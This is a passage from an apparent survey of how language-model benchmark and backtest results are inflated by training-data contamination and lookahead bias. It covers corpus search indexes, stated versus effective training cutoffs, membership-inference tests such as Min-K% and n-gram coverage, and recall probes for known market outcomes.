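Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates the gain from contamination on each benchmark, using 8-gram matching and a separate threshold for each, largely as Singh and colleagues recommend. Other developers' reports often give less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix and mentions deduplication and classification among the cleaning methods, but its table of contents lists no section on benchmark contamination. Outsiders can't check for matches themselves without the training data.

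Even an open and careful developer can miss contamination by checking the wrong stage of training. The team behind *Olmo 3* (2025), a model with published training data, built its own n-gram tool and used it mainly on midtraining, a late part of pretraining, because models seem to memorise most strongly near the end of training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) then found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the team had reported scores. The copies were in the reinforcement learning data, which is used after midtraining. Outside researchers could find them only because the data were public, and the Olmo team has since fixed the error.

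### Searchable corpora

Checking one benchmark against one corpus takes a single pass through the text, but answering any question about any string within seconds requires an index. The classic index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. However, the index takes up several times as much space as the text.

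In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of open web text and put a search page online. Their index, a compressed relative of the suffix array, takes up only 44% as much space as the corpus, and building it would take 50 days on a single machine. They then split each item from 24 benchmarks into 50-character strings and called the item dirty if at least 80% of its strings occurred anywhere in the corpus.

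In DCLM-baseline, an open pretraining corpus of 17 terabytes, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU questions were dirty. Of all the dirty benchmark items found in that corpus, about 83% appeared with the correct answer, exactly as in the benchmark. Another 11% appeared without the answer, and about 1% were false alarms, such as the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a line of unrelated dialogue.

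In DCLM-baseline, whose text runs to 2022, 0.2% of the GSM8K problems were dirty, compared with 5.5% in a crawl from January 2025. The newer crawl also contained three of the 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, which took place after DCLM-baseline's text ends. These figures describe text available to developers, who may have filtered some of it out.

The index finds only exact, case-sensitive matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search engine for very large corpora that also finds near matches. The engine flagged 36 test items that exact search had not flagged, and a manual check found that many of them matched text with the same meaning.

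Spiesberger and colleagues searched more systematically for texts with similar meaning. They converted a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and all of its post-training data, into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar content. A language model then judged which of the texts closest to each test item were "semantic duplicates", texts from which one could learn to solve the item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. An exact search of DCLM-baseline had found only 0.4% of MBPP to be dirty.

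They then reproduced the published filters for GPT-3, GPT-4, Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and some standard alternatives, and ran them on the duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. This confirms on a large scale what Yao and colleagues' translated test sets had suggested, that matching by wording can miss contamination.

The figure for MBPP needs some care, however, because programmers were writing solutions to exercises like flattening a nested list long before any benchmark included them. Much of this overlap is not contamination by the privacy test of Angulo and colleagues, since keeping MBPP secret would not have prevented it. N-gram matching has the opposite bias, because it counts a harmless quotation and misses a faithful paraphrase. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models, tries to combine the two kinds of matching. It uses a weighted 5-gram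 search over the pretraining data and an embedding search over the fine-tuning data, and excludes texts that are merely on the same subject.

### Why matching mostly misses later news

All of these methods look for text that resembles the test item, but any later report of the outcome can reveal it, even if its wording is different. A newspaper report from early 2024 that output had shrunk for a second consecutive quarter might answer the question about a recession in 2023 without sharing even three words in a row with it.

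Text matching can also miss contamination when a filter ignores n-grams found in more than ten documents. This rule is sensible for boilerplate, but the outcome of a major event appears in thousands of documents, often in the same words from the same news agency. If such a sentence matched a test question, the filter would discard the match.

An embedding search would at least find articles about the right country's economy. But it would return forecasts from 2022 along with reports from 2024, and only the reports are a leak. A tester needs reliable document dates to tell the forecasts from the reports, and web text often lacks them.

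Text matching works when the training data include a prediction-market page with the question and its result, because that page repeats the question word for word. A tester who knows the outcome can also search for statements of it, as researchers have done with central-bank texts in the corpus of OLMo-2, an older open model. A match proves that the revealing text was available to the model, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because the text may report the outcome in words the tester didn't search for.

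### Stated and effective cutoffs

Checking when the training text ends is simpler than searching it for the outcome. If the text ends before the outcome became known, no document in it can reveal the outcome, so no search is needed. However, the cutoff date a developer states can be earlier or later than the date the model's knowledge suggests.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed how a model's knowledge can appear to stop too early. (They are not the Cheng and colleagues who wrote the contamination survey.) They collected one version per month of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a high probability to the words of a text, which usually means that the model was trained on very similar text. The month with the lowest average perplexity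 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For three models trained on the Pile, a well-documented open corpus, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. For the RedPajama models it gave mid-2019, although their developers had included a copy from March 2023. The researchers searched the training data for the cause and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. Most had come in through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose new releases contain many old copies of pages. Deduplication should have removed the extra copies but often failed, sometimes because two pages differed only in their spacing.

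So old text can outweigh new text in a model's training. This matters to someone who wants up-to-date tax advice, an example from Cheng and colleagues. In a backtest, the effective cutoff can mislead because it marks where the model's knowledge is densest, and the model may also have trained on newer text. A RedPajama model looks as if its training data stopped in 2019, but it trained on an encyclopedia from 2023, so a test that used it to "forecast" the events of 2021 would be badly contaminated.

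A model can also have information about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that some developers' cutoffs may cover only pretraining, while the preference data they collect afterwards, in which people compare a model's answers, can contain traces of later events. System prompts, the hidden instructions a company puts before every conversation, can also supply later information. The prompt for Anthropic's chat service reportedly included who had become US president in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. A system prompt does not change the model's parameters, but a backtest run through the chat service would include it.

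### Several cutoffs in one model

The perplexity method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which companies with closed models seldom provide in full. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated cutoffs from answers alone. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, drafted about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week of news, choosing facts that nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. DeepSeek-V3 also graded each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 against the correct ones. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to look for changepoints, dates at which a model's average score shifts abruptly.

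| Model | Stated cutoff | Changepoints found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

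Many models had more than one changepoint. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may correspond to stages of training, with a large first round of data and a smaller update later.

That may be right, but in their own results at least a dozen models, from nine companies, have a changepoint in February 2023. It would be odd for so many companies to have ended a training stage in the same month. A change in a web source they all use would explain the shared date, and so would questions that became harder around then.

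This method estimates the earliest probable cutoff, but a backtest needs the latest possible one, so the method's errors mostly make contaminated events look clean. GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.19 on events after September 2023, although OpenAI gives July 2024 as its cutoff. Guessing alone could explain a score that low, since another model in the study averaged about 0.27 on events after its cutoff through lucky guesses and grading errors. But the training data could still have included a few months of thinly covered news that didn't show up in the scores, and even weak information can shift a probability forecast. The second changepoint for GPT-3.5 Turbo, seven months after the stated date, hints at this kind of knowledge. Comparisons of scores before and after a cutoff are subject to all of these uncertainties.

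Refusals make the answers still harder to interpret. Developers train many models to decline questions about events after a certain date, so a model may refuse questions about events it knows about. GPT-4o refused 99% of the questions after its changepoint. The changepoint matches OpenAI's stated cutoff, but it would appear at the same date if the model had only learned to refuse questions about later events.

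Paleka and colleagues tried to get past the refusals in the same version of GPT-4o. Asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt stating that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, the model gave the correct date, November 15. Officials did not announce the meeting until November 8. The answer looks like knowledge from after the stated cutoff of October 2023, but the researchers say they can't confirm this. Since October, the press had been discussing a November visit by Xi, and the model could have guessed the most likely day.

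### The release date as a bound

A tester can avoid most of these problems by using the release date instead. Nobody can train a model on text written after its parameters were fixed, so Paleka and colleagues call the release date a strict upper bound on the cutoff. The release date doesn't depend on the developer's records, on what the cutoff was meant to cover, or on whether the model will answer.

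The release date is the firmest bound for open-weight models, because anyone can keep the published file and check that it hasn't changed. Most companies that offer a model only through their own servers also don't change a numbered version after release, but outsiders can't check this directly, and Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date less reliable for these models. A tester should at least request a dated version rather than the current one. The bound applies only to what the model learned in training, so a system prompt or a search tool can still supply later information.

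A tester who uses only questions that resolve after a model's release has to give up those that resolve between the true cutoff and the release. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, that could be as much as ten months of questions. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise, but they note that the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking. Claude Fable 5.1 has a June cutoff and was released on September 1, so a three-month buffer would end after the release and exclude more questions than the release-date rule.

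## Tests of whether a model has seen a text

Most developers don't release their training data, so outsiders can't search it for a test item. They can instead run a membership test to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given text. These tests work because training on a text makes a model better at predicting it. The effect is often faint, and much of the evidence that the tests can detect it comes from comparing old texts with new ones, which is a serious flaw for backtests.

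### Scoring a text by its least likely words

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word piece) that could come next in a text. The simplest membership test averages the log-probabilities of the text's actual tokens and counts the text as seen if the average is high. This test gives false positives on predictable text, such as a standard legal disclaimer, because any competent model assigns high probabilities to its words whether or not it trained on that document.

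Shi and co-authors proposed Min-K% in 2023 to get around this. It ignores the easy tokens and averages only over the hardest ones:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E

E is the set of the k% of tokens in the text x to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, and |E| is the number of tokens in E. A score closer to zero suggests that the model trained on the text.

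The opening of the bakery problem, "A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning", has eight tokens if each word counts as one. With k = 25, E contains two of them, probably "baker" and "14", since many other trades and numbers would fit. If a model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.002 and 0.01, their natural logarithms are −6.21 and −4.61, so the score is −5.41. A second model, which trained on the problem, might give them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.2, for a score of −3.11. Both models would give "in the morning" high probabilities, so including those words would reduce the difference between the scores.

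A later variant, Min-K%++, also considers what else the model could have produced. It replaces each log-probability with

(log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible tokens at that position, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Suppose "14" has a probability of 1%. If the model spread its probability roughly evenly over a hundred numbers, 1% is about as high as any token could get there, and the variant gives a score near zero. If the model instead gave 97% to one other word and 1% to each of three alternatives, the score is −5.7. Min-K% treats the two cases alike.

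Another way to correct for easy texts is to subtract the score that a second model, the reference model, gives the same text. Ideally the reference model was never trained on the text, but such a model is hard to find because developers mostly collect the same web pages.

### Shuffling a benchmark

The ordering test of Oren and co-authors also uses probabilities, but it applies to a whole benchmark. Suppose someone publishes a file of 500 quiz questions in no particular order. A model that never trained on the file should give the published order no higher probability than a random shuffle. The tester computes the log-probability of the published order and of, say, 999 shuffles. With an uncontaminated model, the published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest.

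With this test, the tester knows the false-alarm rate in advance, which is unusual among these methods. The test also needs no unseen texts for comparison. However, it will miss contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training, and it gives false alarms if the published order is meaningful, for instance if the questions run from easy to hard. It is also unsuitable for news reports, because they have a natural order by date.

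### Tests that need only the model's text

Companies that sell access to closed models increasingly withhold token probabilities, which rules out all the tests above. Other tests use only the text that a model writes.

In guided completion, which Golchin and Surdeanu introduced, the tester gives the model the first part of a benchmark item and asks for the rest, once naming the benchmark and once without naming it. If the completion is closer to the original wording when the benchmark is named, the model has probably trained on the benchmark. A poor completion is harder to interpret, because a chat model may paraphrase or decline even when it could have recited the item.

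Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, did not name the benchmark to the model. They gave it the first half of a text, sampled 50 or 100 continuations, and compared each with the true second half. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of words in the true ending that belong to a sufficiently long run of words also found in the continuation. They could take the highest coverage among the samples, since one near-perfect recitation reveals more about whether the model has seen the text than many failures do.

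The second half of the bakery problem is "many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in all?" Suppose the model continues with "many in the afternoon. How many loaves did she sell that day?" If only matching runs of at least three words count, the first seven of the twelve words are covered, or 58%. A model could easily write this continuation without having trained on the problem. As with Min-K%, a score means little until the tester knows how unseen texts of the same kind score.

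### An audit one token at a time

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that needs only single predicted tokens. The tester gives the model a document up to some position and records whether it predicts the next token correctly. The tester then repeats this with excerpts from three similar documents placed before the document.

The excerpts usually help a model that never trained on this kind of document, because they supply vocabulary and phrasing. If the model has trained on such documents, it already predicts many tokens correctly from memory, and the excerpts can disturb those predictions. In an example with Pythia-410M, a small open model, adding excerpts to a patent text from the training data corrected 2 predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong. For a patent text from 2025, it corrected 10 and made 1 wrong. The contamination score is the share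 of changed predictions that went from right to wrong, which is 0.85 for the first text and 0.09 for the second.

Only about one position in ten changes, so a full scan is wasteful. Lau and colleagues instead query 16 positions per document, choosing those where the preceding words also occur in the excerpts. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

The new test was evaluated on 11 open models with known training data. AUC measures how reliably a test scores seen texts, or collections of texts, above unseen ones. For whole collections, the new test's AUC was 0.952, compared with 0.599 for Min-K% and 0.732 for the best competing test that uses only text. For single documents its AUC was 0.780, so it is better suited to detecting whether a model trained on a benchmark than whether it trained on a particular question.

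| Test | What the tester needs from the model | What the tester compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Min-K% | The probability of each token in the text | The score with a threshold |
| Min-K%++ | The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position | The score with a threshold |
| Reference model | Token probabilities, from two models | The two models' scores |
| Ordering test | The probability of a whole benchmark file | The published order with shuffles |
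| Guided completion | One or two written completions | Prompts with and without the benchmark's name |
| N-gram coverage | Many written continuations | The continuations with the true ending |
| Lau and colleagues' audit | Single next tokens, continuing a text that the tester supplies | Predictions with and without related excerpts |

### Completing bills and headlines

Ludwig and colleagues ran a completion test on data that economists might use for forecasting. They sampled 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress from 1973 to 2016, gave GPT-4o the first half of each bill's description, and asked for the rest. It completed 344 of the descriptions exactly, as well as 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019.

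Some exact completions are stronger evidence than others. The description of one bill, which would change the boundary of Crater Lake National Park, ends by naming the state, Oregon. Anyone who knows the park could supply that ending. But one headline reports that a bank's sales of $3.9 billion missed an estimate of $4.01 billion, and a model that completed those figures correctly would almost certainly have trained on the headline or something close to it. Ludwig and colleagues also found that the inexact completions were much closer in meaning to the originals than two random bills are to each other. That is weaker evidence, since the model had already been given half of each description.

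They then told GPT-4o to ignore any information from after a certain date, which for the bills was the date of introduction. It still completed 330 descriptions exactly, and the number of exact headlines rose from 60 to 73. The rise may be chance, but the instruction did not stop the recitation. A model following the instruction could still recite a bill's description if that description existed on the day of introduction.

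For a backtest, the larger problem is that a completion test checks whether the model has memorised the input, while the leak that matters is knowledge of the outcome. A model may have memorised the description of the Crater Lake bill without knowing whether the bill passed, or the bank's headline without knowing what the bank's shares did next. It may also know that a famous bill became law without being able to recite the official description.

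Ludwig and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict from the descriptions whether each bill would pass. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate, which they attribute to the presence of the bills' text in its training data. However, only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate, so always answering "no" would have been right slightly more often, 92.6% and 94.0% of the time. The accuracy figures are therefore no evidence that the model knew which bills had passed, although the completions show that it had trained on at least some of the descriptions.

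### When the test detects the period

To check whether a membership test works, researchers need some texts that a model trained on and some that it didn't. When the training data are closed, they usually treat old texts as seen and texts from after the training cutoff as unseen. The widely used WikiMIA collection, for example, contains Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and from after the start of 2023. A test can separate the two groups by picking up differences in names, topics or style, without detecting whether the model trained on any particular page.

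Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much a difference in dates between seen and unseen texts affects these tests. They used the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, comes with a randomly chosen test set that the developers kept out of training. When the seen and unseen Wikipedia articles came from the same period, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.517 for the largest model, barely better than chance (0.5). The reference-model test did best, with 0.579. When they replaced the unseen articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, the AUCs rose to 0.719 and 0.796 respectively.

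*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem more plainly. It compared older Wikipedia text from the Pile's held-out set with text from after 2023, neither of which the Pythia models had trained on. Min-K% still picked out the older text as "seen" with an AUC of about 0.7, roughly the same as on WikiMIA.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested "blind" methods, which guess whether a text was in the training data from the text alone, without using a model. On WikiMIA, a rule that checks whether the latest date mentioned in a passage falls before 2023 identified 52.3% of the seen texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. The best published membership test, which had access to a model, identified 43.2%. A simple classifier based on which words occur identified 94.7%.

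Blind methods did better than the best reported test on all eight collections that Das and colleagues examined. Four of them show how varied the clues can be:

| Collection | Measure | Best membership test | Blind method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA: pages about events before 2017 and after 2022 | Seen texts caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA: well-known books and books first published from 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
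| Scientific papers from February and March 2023 | Seen texts caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books from 1850–1910, added to the site before and after February 2019 | Seen texts caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The Gutenberg researchers had matched the two groups by year of publication. But the site had changed the text it adds at the front of each book, including a web link whose ending went from ".htm" to ".html", and the blind method used such details to tell the groups apart. Even a one-month difference can matter, since papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain certain terms, including "GPT-4", the name of a model released that March.

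In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs. It separated the two groups in WikiMIA with an AUC of 0.99, mostly using years such as "2014" and "2023". On BookMIA it reached 0.94, helped by contractions such as "didn't". On random splits of the Pile, where it should do no better than chance, its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55.

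If a blind method succeeds on a collection, this proves that the collection is unsuitable for evaluating membership tests, but not that any particular test exploits the same clues. The experiments of Duan and colleagues and Maini and colleagues changed only the period of the texts or removed the seen texts entirely, so they show that Min-K% does exploit these clues.

### Why the signal is so weak

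Developers usually train a model about once on most of its pretraining data, so a single document leaves little trace among billions of others. Duan and colleagues found that membership tests improved steadily as the number of passes over the same data increased. This suggests that the tests should work better for benchmarks that appear many times in the training data.

Seen and unseen text also overlap, because a model can train on much of an article's wording without training on the article itself. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's unseen Wikipedia articles occur somewhere in the Pile's training data.

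Discarding the unseen texts that overlap most with the training data can raise a test's score, but it leaves an unrepresentative set of unseen texts. When Duan and colleagues kept only those that shared at most 20% of their seven-word runs with the training data, the AUC of Min-K% on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. Meeus and colleagues then ran their bag-of-words classifier on medical papers selected by the same rule, and it separated seen from unseen papers with an AUC of 0.78, so the apparent improvement in Min-K% shows little about the test itself.

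These tests can also miss slightly altered copies of training texts. Duan and colleagues replaced one token at random in texts that a model had trained on. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of unseen texts, the reference-model test flagged under 1% of the altered copies. A lightly edited test question is still contamination, but the test may well miss it.

### Why backtests suffer most

Someone who runs a benchmark can, in principle, avoid confusing when a text was written with whether it was in the training data. They can write 2,000 questions at the same time, publish a random half and keep the rest private. If the public half later scores as more familiar to a model, the age of the questions can't explain the difference.

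A backtest offers no such comparison. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model with a training cutoff of June 2026 trained on a local newspaper's March 2024 report of a factory closure. The only texts the model certainly did not train on were written after June 2026, so they come from a different period than the report. The report uses the names and phrases of early 2024, which also appear in thousands of other documents the model trained on. It would therefore tend to score as "seen" even if the newspaper had blocked every web crawler.

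The test would then show only that the model had been trained on the language of 2024, which its cutoff date already implied. A low score would not rule out contamination, because the training data could have included information about the closure from a company report or a later article on unemployment in the town.

The period signal is useful for dating the training data as a whole, which is what the perplexity method in *Dated Data* does. Duan and colleagues also accept that telling old texts from new ones is a realistic task with practical uses. But it is a mistake to treat the result as evidence about an individual document.

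### Same-period controls

Hallinan and colleagues built a fairer collection from Wikipedia summaries that editors had changed. They counted the version from the end of 2016 as seen and a version from 2024 or later as unseen, so both groups cover the same subjects. On a WikiMIA-style collection, which uses different pages from before 2017 and after March 2024, n-gram coverage had an AUC of 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older model. On the paired versions of the same summaries, the AUCs were 0.55 and 0.64. GPT-4o therefore appears far more exposed than GPT-3.5 Instruct on the WikiMIA-style collection but less exposed on the paired summaries.

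The comparison may be too harsh, because a revised summary often keeps much of its old wording, and the model may have trained on that part. Still, the large fall for GPT-4o suggests that most of the earlier success came from differences between the pages.

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues propose, accepts that evidence about one text is weak and adds it up over many. Suppose a writer suspects that a company trained a model on her published work. The procedure has four steps:

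1. She supplies a set of published passages and a set of comparable passages that she never released.
2. A neutral party runs 52 membership tests, many of them close variants of each other, on part of both sets.
3. A linear model learns which of those tests distinguish the two sets for this kind of writing.
4. The neutral party applies the resulting weights to the remaining passages and uses a t-test to check whether the published ones score as more familiar on average.

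Step 3 matters because no single test worked on every kind of text. A test based on swapping in synonyms did well on philosophy papers but worse than chance on medical abstracts. On the largest Pythia model, the combined procedure distinguished training text from held-out text in all 20 subsets of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1 and often far below. When both sets came from held-out text, it gave no false positives. A thousand passages were enough for every subset, and about a hundred were enough for more than half.

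The method requires token probabilities and an unseen set that differs from the suspect set only by chance. Maini and colleagues suggest that a writer could use unpublished drafts. But rejected drafts may be less polished than the published text, and the test could detect that difference instead of whether the model trained on the text. A benchmark meets the condition much better if its makers held back a random part of it. For news, the tester would need unpublished articles from the same weeks as the published ones, which a newspaper might have but an outside forecaster will not.

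Meeus and colleagues describe other ways to make a fair comparison. Developers can plant unique random sequences in the training data, keep a random part of the data out of training, or fine-tune a model on a randomly chosen set of texts. Researchers can use any of the three to check whether a test works. The first two require influence over the training data, and a test that works on a small fine-tuned model may not work on a frontier model.

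Lau and colleagues faced the same objection, since most of their unseen collections were newer than the models' training data. A classifier given only the texts reached an AUC of 0.718 on their collections, so age and subject gave some indication of which ones the models had seen. But it detected none of the seen collections at a 5% false-alarm rate, while their audit detected 89%.

They also fine-tuned 14 models, each on a randomly chosen subset of 16 collections. The audit's AUC was 0.858, lower than before but well above guessing. Min-K%'s AUC rose to 0.879, probably because the models had just trained intensively on a small amount of text.

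In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned Pythia-410M on the maths problems in GSM8K, on a set of programming exercises, on both or on neither. A text classifier can tell the two sets apart perfectly, but the audit gave them similar scores when the model had trained on both or on neither. When it had trained on only one, that one scored far higher (0.53 against 0.07 for the maths problems, 0.64 against 0.07 for the exercises). This is good evidence that the score depends on whether the model has trained on a text, but it doesn't show how much of the original 0.952 came from the age of the texts.

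### After post-training, and in frontier models

Companies mostly sell models that have gone through post-training. In the open models that Lau and colleagues audited, post-training mostly did not hide the traces of pretraining. Fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences left the AUC for whole collections unchanged or slightly higher in every model family but one. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, it fell from 0.910 to 0.859.

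Text used in fine-tuning should be easier to detect, because the dataset is small and the model was trained on it recently. Hallinan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.92 for Min-K% on the fine-tuning data of TÜLU-65B, an open model. But their unseen examples came from instruction datasets that TÜLU's developers had considered and left out, so the score may partly reflect differences between the datasets.

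Lau and colleagues, however, got no clear answer for any of the five commercial frontier models they audited, at a total cost of about $133. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts that the developers had very likely trained on scored close to texts from 2026. MMLU, which has been widely available online for years, scored no higher than the 2026 texts on any of the five models. This is probably because a strong model already predicts most of an ordinary text correctly, so the excerpts change few predictions and the score depends on a few tokens.

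The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were unusable. Without the excerpts, both models replied as an assistant about 93% of the time instead of continuing the document. Opus 4.5 received the highest possible contamination score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, because of three changed predictions in a single document. The audit also requires the user to write the start of the model's reply, a feature some companies have removed from newer models.

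Tests that measure how well a model predicts or completes a question could also miss questions that the model practised on many times during reinforcement learning. Developers use this stage heavily for models that reason at length before answering. The model writes its own solutions, and the developer's software rewards the correct ones. Training then raises the probability of similar solutions, but does not directly teach the model to predict the wording of the question. The copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data were in this stage.

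## Tests of whether a model already knows an outcome

Membership tests check for traces of a particular text, but a model may have learned the outcome from a different one. Researchers have therefore also built tests that check directly for knowledge of the outcome. Most compare a model's answers about past events with what someone could have said at the time, and the difficult part is working out the latter.

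### Events that nobody could foresee

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing events that a forecaster without later information could not predict. They split an outcome into a part that is predictable from the information available at the as-of date and a remainder, ε, that isn't. By definition, nothing known at that date correlates with ε, so if a model's forecasts correlate with ε, the model must have later information.

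Their first test used the investor calls from autumn 2019, before anyone had coined the name Covid-19. They gave Llama 2 70B the openings of 1,000 calls and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The prompt told the model to consider only information up to the call. Covid-19 still appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Without that instruction, it appeared in 12.2%. (The figure of more than a quarter that Ludwig and colleagues give for this experiment probably reflects a broader count, in which "supply chain" was enough. That share was 26.6%.)

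Vaguer terms were also more common in the predictions for 2020. "Covid-19", "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of them, compared with 2.2% of the predictions for 2019 that the model made from calls in autumn 2018. When "supply chain" was added to the search terms, the shares were 26.6% and 19.7%. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because the trade dispute between the United States and China gave companies good reason to worry about supply chains in 2019.

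The second test used close elections, whose outcomes political scientists often treat as random. Sarkar and Vafa gave the model biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. Even in races with a margin of 0.5% to 2%, it picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics whose editors update pages after elections. Unless the researchers removed every later edit, some of this accuracy may come from hints in the biographies rather than from the model's training.

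Sarkar and Vafa call their tests one-sided. A positive result is close to proof of a leak if the event was unforeseeable and the inputs didn't reveal it. A negative result is only weak evidence that there was no leak, because a model can favor an outcome it remembers without using a phrase from a later year. Few events are completely unforeseeable. A recession usually has some warning signs, so a correct forecast of one could reflect skill rather than a leak.

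### A question with only a name and a date

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, use a recall probe that works for ordinary events too. They give a model a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The prompt contains no news, and the model has to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure, Lookahead Propensity (LAP), is

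LAP = P(up) + P(down)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. A LAP near 1 means that the model commits to a direction, and a LAP near 0 means that it declines to.

On July 28, 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. At one point the next day its shares were up about 318%. When Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B only Kodak's name, its symbol and the date July 29, 2020, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If the same model predicts a rise when shown the Kodak headline, that prediction is weak evidence of how well it reads headlines.

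A model can also be confidently wrong, so a high LAP doesn't show that it knows the outcome. Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether P(up) − P(down) predicted actual returns. Across 91,357 pairs of companies and days from 2012 to 2023, it did so only in the half with the higher LAP.

Remembered outcomes inflate a backtest only if they affect the forecasts. To test for this, Gao and colleagues had the model rate news headlines as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price, and fitted the regression

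next-day return = φ × rating + η × LAP + δ × (rating × LAP) + company effect + date effect + error

The coefficient δ measures how much more strongly the ratings predict returns when the model also answers that it knows the outcome. The estimates, in percentage points, were 0.141 for φ and 0.162 for δ (t = 3.64, above the usual threshold of about 2). A good headline went with a return 0.14 points higher than a neutral one when LAP was 0, and 0.30 points higher when LAP was 1.

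They repeated the test with capital spending, which the model predicted two quarters ahead from transcripts of companies' calls with investors. The sample had 106,994 company-quarters from 2006 to 2020. The model's answers indicated far less recall, with an average LAP of 0.028 compared with 0.414 for share prices. δ was again positive, though only just significant (t = 2.01). A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP strengthened the model's predictions by about 12% for capital spending and 32% for returns.

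The regression comes from a simple model of contamination:

forecast = honest forecast + γ × LAP × ε

ε is again the unpredictable part of the outcome, and γ is the share of its memory that the model uses, from 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues prove that a positive δ implies a γ above 0 under certain conditions, one of which is that the leak is only partial. If a model stated every outcome from memory, outcomes would rise one for one with its forecasts, as they do on average for an honest, well-calibrated forecaster. The regression slope would therefore be the same in both cases.

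The test also requires ε to have the same variance at every level of LAP, which is doubtful for share prices. Average LAP peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. Because the rating can only be −1, 0 or +1, the same rating will go with a larger return on volatile days if prices react more strongly to news then, and this alone could make δ positive.

### What happens after the cutoff

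LAP collapsed at the model's training cutoff of December 2023 and stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024. This is good evidence that LAP depends on what was in the training data, although learned refusals could produce the same collapse.

δ also lost its significance after the cutoff, with t = 1.06 for returns and 1.35 for capital spending. Gao and colleagues read this as confirmation that memory had caused the earlier effect. But LAP hardly varied after the cutoff, so the regression could not have detected much of an interaction, whatever had caused the earlier one.

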